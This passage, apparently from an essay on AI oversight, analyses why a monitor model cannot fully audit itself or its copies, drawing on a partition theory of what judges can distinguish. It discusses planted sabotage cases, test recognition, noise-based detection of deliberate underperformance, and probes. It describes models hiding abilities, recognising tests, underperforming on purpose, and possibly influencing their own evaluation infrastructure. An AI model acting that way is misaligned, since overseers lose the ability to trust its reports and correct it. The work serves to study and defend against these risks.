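Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objects that real people are not ideal reasoners, and describes cases where believing oneself an anti-expert makes a person more rational. The objection also applies to language models, since their stated probabilities may not be consistent. The original argument still allows M to criticise its past verdicts. For example, M can conclude that most of last month's were wrong, provided that it no longer holds them.

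### Cases a judge cannot tell apart

Even a perfectly honest M may be unable to report a blind spot. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general account of this that describes each judge by what it can distinguish. Cases that a judge can't tell apart form a group, and the complete set of groups is the judge's partition. The theory's central assumption is that a judge's output depends only on which group a case belongs to.

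Mahran's worked example uses solutions to maths problems. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible cases. A judge that looks only at the final answer sorts these cases into ten pairs, each with one valid and one flawed solution, and gives both solutions in a pair the same verdict.

If a judge gives the same outputs for two different solutions, its reports about itself are also the same, because those reports are outputs too. It therefore can't discover what it is missing by looking at the solutions one at a time. Mahran concludes that no judge can certify the limit of its own ability to tell solutions apart. Showing the judge both solutions together creates a new case, and the theory doesn't rule out that the judge would notice the difference there.

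When one system tests another, a pass also sets a minimum on what the tested system can distinguish, but no maximum. If the tested system can't distinguish two cases that the judge can, it must answer both the same way, so it fails at least one when no answer is acceptable for both. A system that can distinguish everything the judge can distinguishes enough to pass every test the judge can grade, and it can hide any further abilities. When M tests its copy M′, both draw the same distinctions, so no test that M can grade will expose a distinction that both miss.

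In Mahran's theory, an added monitor helps only if it distinguishes two cases that no existing monitor can tell apart. Suppose the company adds a judge that looks only at the reasoning. This judge can't tell a 3 from an 8 on its own, but the two judges together distinguish all 20 cases. Adding ten more judges that look only at final answers would not help by this standard.

The self-report result follows almost directly from the theory's assumption, so it is interesting mainly for what it rules out. M can't describe a difference that leaves no trace in its processing, however honest it is or however hard it tries. The rule about added monitors is harder to apply because nobody has a list of all the cases that a language model confuses. Mahran notes that testing every case is infeasible, but doesn't estimate how many tests it would take to find one confused pair.

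The theory also assumes that a monitor either always or never makes a given distinction, but real models are less consistent. If M gives a borderline transcript different verdicts on different readings, the majority verdict may be more accurate than a single one, even though the partition hasn't changed. For a company, the correlation between two monitors' misses is a rougher but more usable measure of what the second monitor adds.

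Human supervisors also have partitions, so there are cases they can't tell apart. If M can distinguish some of those cases, its supervisors can confirm that it does if M shows them, but they can't confirm that its answers about those cases are right. Putting a person at the top of the hierarchy therefore doesn't solve the problem that nobody audits the top.

### When only the strongest model can follow the work

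The case for letting a model audit its own kind is clearest when nobody else understands the material. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated AI research could become harder for people to understand, for example if it uses novel mathematics. Automation could also leave researchers with less hands-on experience, so they no longer know a system well enough to spot its errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which using AI reduces the expertise people need to oversee it.

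*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The prediction is about speed, and it doesn't imply that only Claude can understand Claude's work. If human review does become the bottleneck, Claude will probably do more of the reviewing, though this is an inference. Claude would then be judging its own family's work because there are too few other reviewers, even if people could understand any single piece of it.

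### When the claim covers every system

When one of a company's AI systems makes a claim about all of them, the claim also covers the system making it. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has a narrower scope. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic goes unmonitored. The monitor receives each agent's whole conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of the session's end.

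The claim "We monitor nearly all our coding agents" is about systems other than the monitor. The claim "All our AI systems behave as intended" would also cover the monitor, which runs on an OpenAI model. This is an inference from the wording of the claims, and OpenAI does not have to make the second one.

A company can use the monitor M to audit the agents and something else to audit M, but the chain of auditors then ends only when it reaches a person or a non-AI check. Taylor notes that AI systems increasingly monitor other AI systems' reasoning.

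### When the audited model helped build the audit

The third situation is easy to overlook because the auditor may appear to be an independent program. One example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the card, Anthropic used the model under time pressure to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence that infrastructure. The essay objects that the company admitted this circularity without resolving it.

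Google DeepMind faced a similar criticism of its argument that its models were incapable of scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the argument assumed strong oversight of AI used inside the company. If AI systems help write the monitors, evaluators and logging systems that later oversee AI, an AI could attack that oversight, which is no longer an independent safeguard.

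Both sources describe a risk, and neither reports that any model tampered with its tests. Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might misuse their access, including by exploiting or inserting security flaws in critical code, and rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Its assessment excludes honest mistakes, which can also produce wrong results. For example, a model that fixes a crashing test program by skipping the runs that crash could accidentally raise its own score.

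This kind of self-audit is often avoidable. The company can freeze the test program before the new model exists, or have people review every change the model made. It can also run the repaired program on an older model whose score it already knows. If the old model's score has changed, the repair has affected more than the crash. This check would miss a fault that appears only when the program tests the new model.

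### Planted cases with known answers

A company that plants sabotage in a transcript knows the right verdict without relying on M. If M catches all of 300 randomly chosen planted cases, the company can be about 95% confident that M misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. That confidence doesn't extend to kinds of sabotage that nobody thought to plant.

M can also help to plant test cases of sabotage. One instance could alter real transcripts while a separate program records each change, and a new instance could then judge the results without seeing the record. This would reveal sabotage that M can produce but fails to recognise. People and unrelated models should write some of the cases too, because this test would miss sabotage that M can neither produce nor recognise.

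The main danger is that M recognises the test. M has to treat planted and real cases alike, just as the monitor in Rahman's contract must not learn which violations the owner planted. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Experts disagree about whether evidence from scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour is meaningful. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes evidence that this model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly.

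A modest effect suggests the tests are still informative. But if flawed monitors learn to recognise planted cases and behave well on them, they will pass as often as sound ones, and the outside test will become as uninformative as a self-audit. Planted cases made by slightly altering real transcripts are harder to recognise than invented scenarios.

### Models from other developers

Model N, from a second developer, can be useful even if it is weaker than M, because it may catch problems that M misses. In Mahran's terms, their partitions may overlap, with neither judge sharper everywhere. But models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so the company should use planted cases to measure how many of M's misses N catches.

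If N can't follow the whole task, the company can require M to cite the transcript lines that support each verdict and have N check them, which is easier than reviewing a week of work. But M chooses the citations and could leave out relevant material, so N should also receive some randomly chosen passages.

### Human samples

People can check M's work by reading a random sample of the transcripts it cleared, but a sample can easily miss rare failures. If one cleared transcript in 1,000 contains sabotage, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including any. A sample of about 3,000 would raise that to 95%, but the readers would still have to recognise the sabotage.

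Human review also decays in ways other than Sarma's loop, in which reviewers check less as an AI's output becomes more polished. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated requests for approval wear down reviewers' attention until they approve by reflex, and oversight can fail this way long before any visible accident. The external review of DeepMind's argument adds that companies may relax permission checks to save time.

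A small sample that people read carefully is therefore worth more than a large one that they skim. Reviewers should reach a verdict before they see M's, since otherwise they may only repeat it. The company can plant known faults in their sample too, to measure the reviewers' error rate as well as M's.

### Internals and records that M cannot change

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple program that looks for a particular feature, such as a sign of deception. According to Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight*, developers are starting to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

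A probe that finds a difference between two internal states shows that the difference exists, but a probe that finds none may be too coarse to detect one. Mahran proves that a probe can establish that there is no difference only if it loses none of the information in the state it reads. Probes can therefore provide evidence against M more readily than they can clear it.

Disturbing a model can reveal more than watching it. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Ordinary models got worse as the noise grew, but models that were underperforming on purpose sometimes improved, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. When the researchers had instructed models to underperform, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. The same method might expose a monitor that deliberately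 clears certain agents, though the experiments tested ability, not monitoring. It would not expose an unintentional blind spot, because there is no hidden skill to uncover.

Ordinary records are also useful. Suppose M reports that it read all 40 of A3's files, but a log that M can't edit shows that it opened only 12. The company has caught an error in M's self-report without knowing anything about M's internals. Mahran makes the more general point that a model that controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, can use it to hide something only if no other source reveals it. This holds if the auditor compares the sources and the model can't affect the others.

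Taylor and colleagues find that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. For example, models now often reason in text that people can read, but future models may not. Taylor's summary recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that a model doesn't learn to produce reassuring signals in those sources. The held-back sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones developers train on. A probe doesn't meet that standard if M helped design it and is the only system that interprets its readings.
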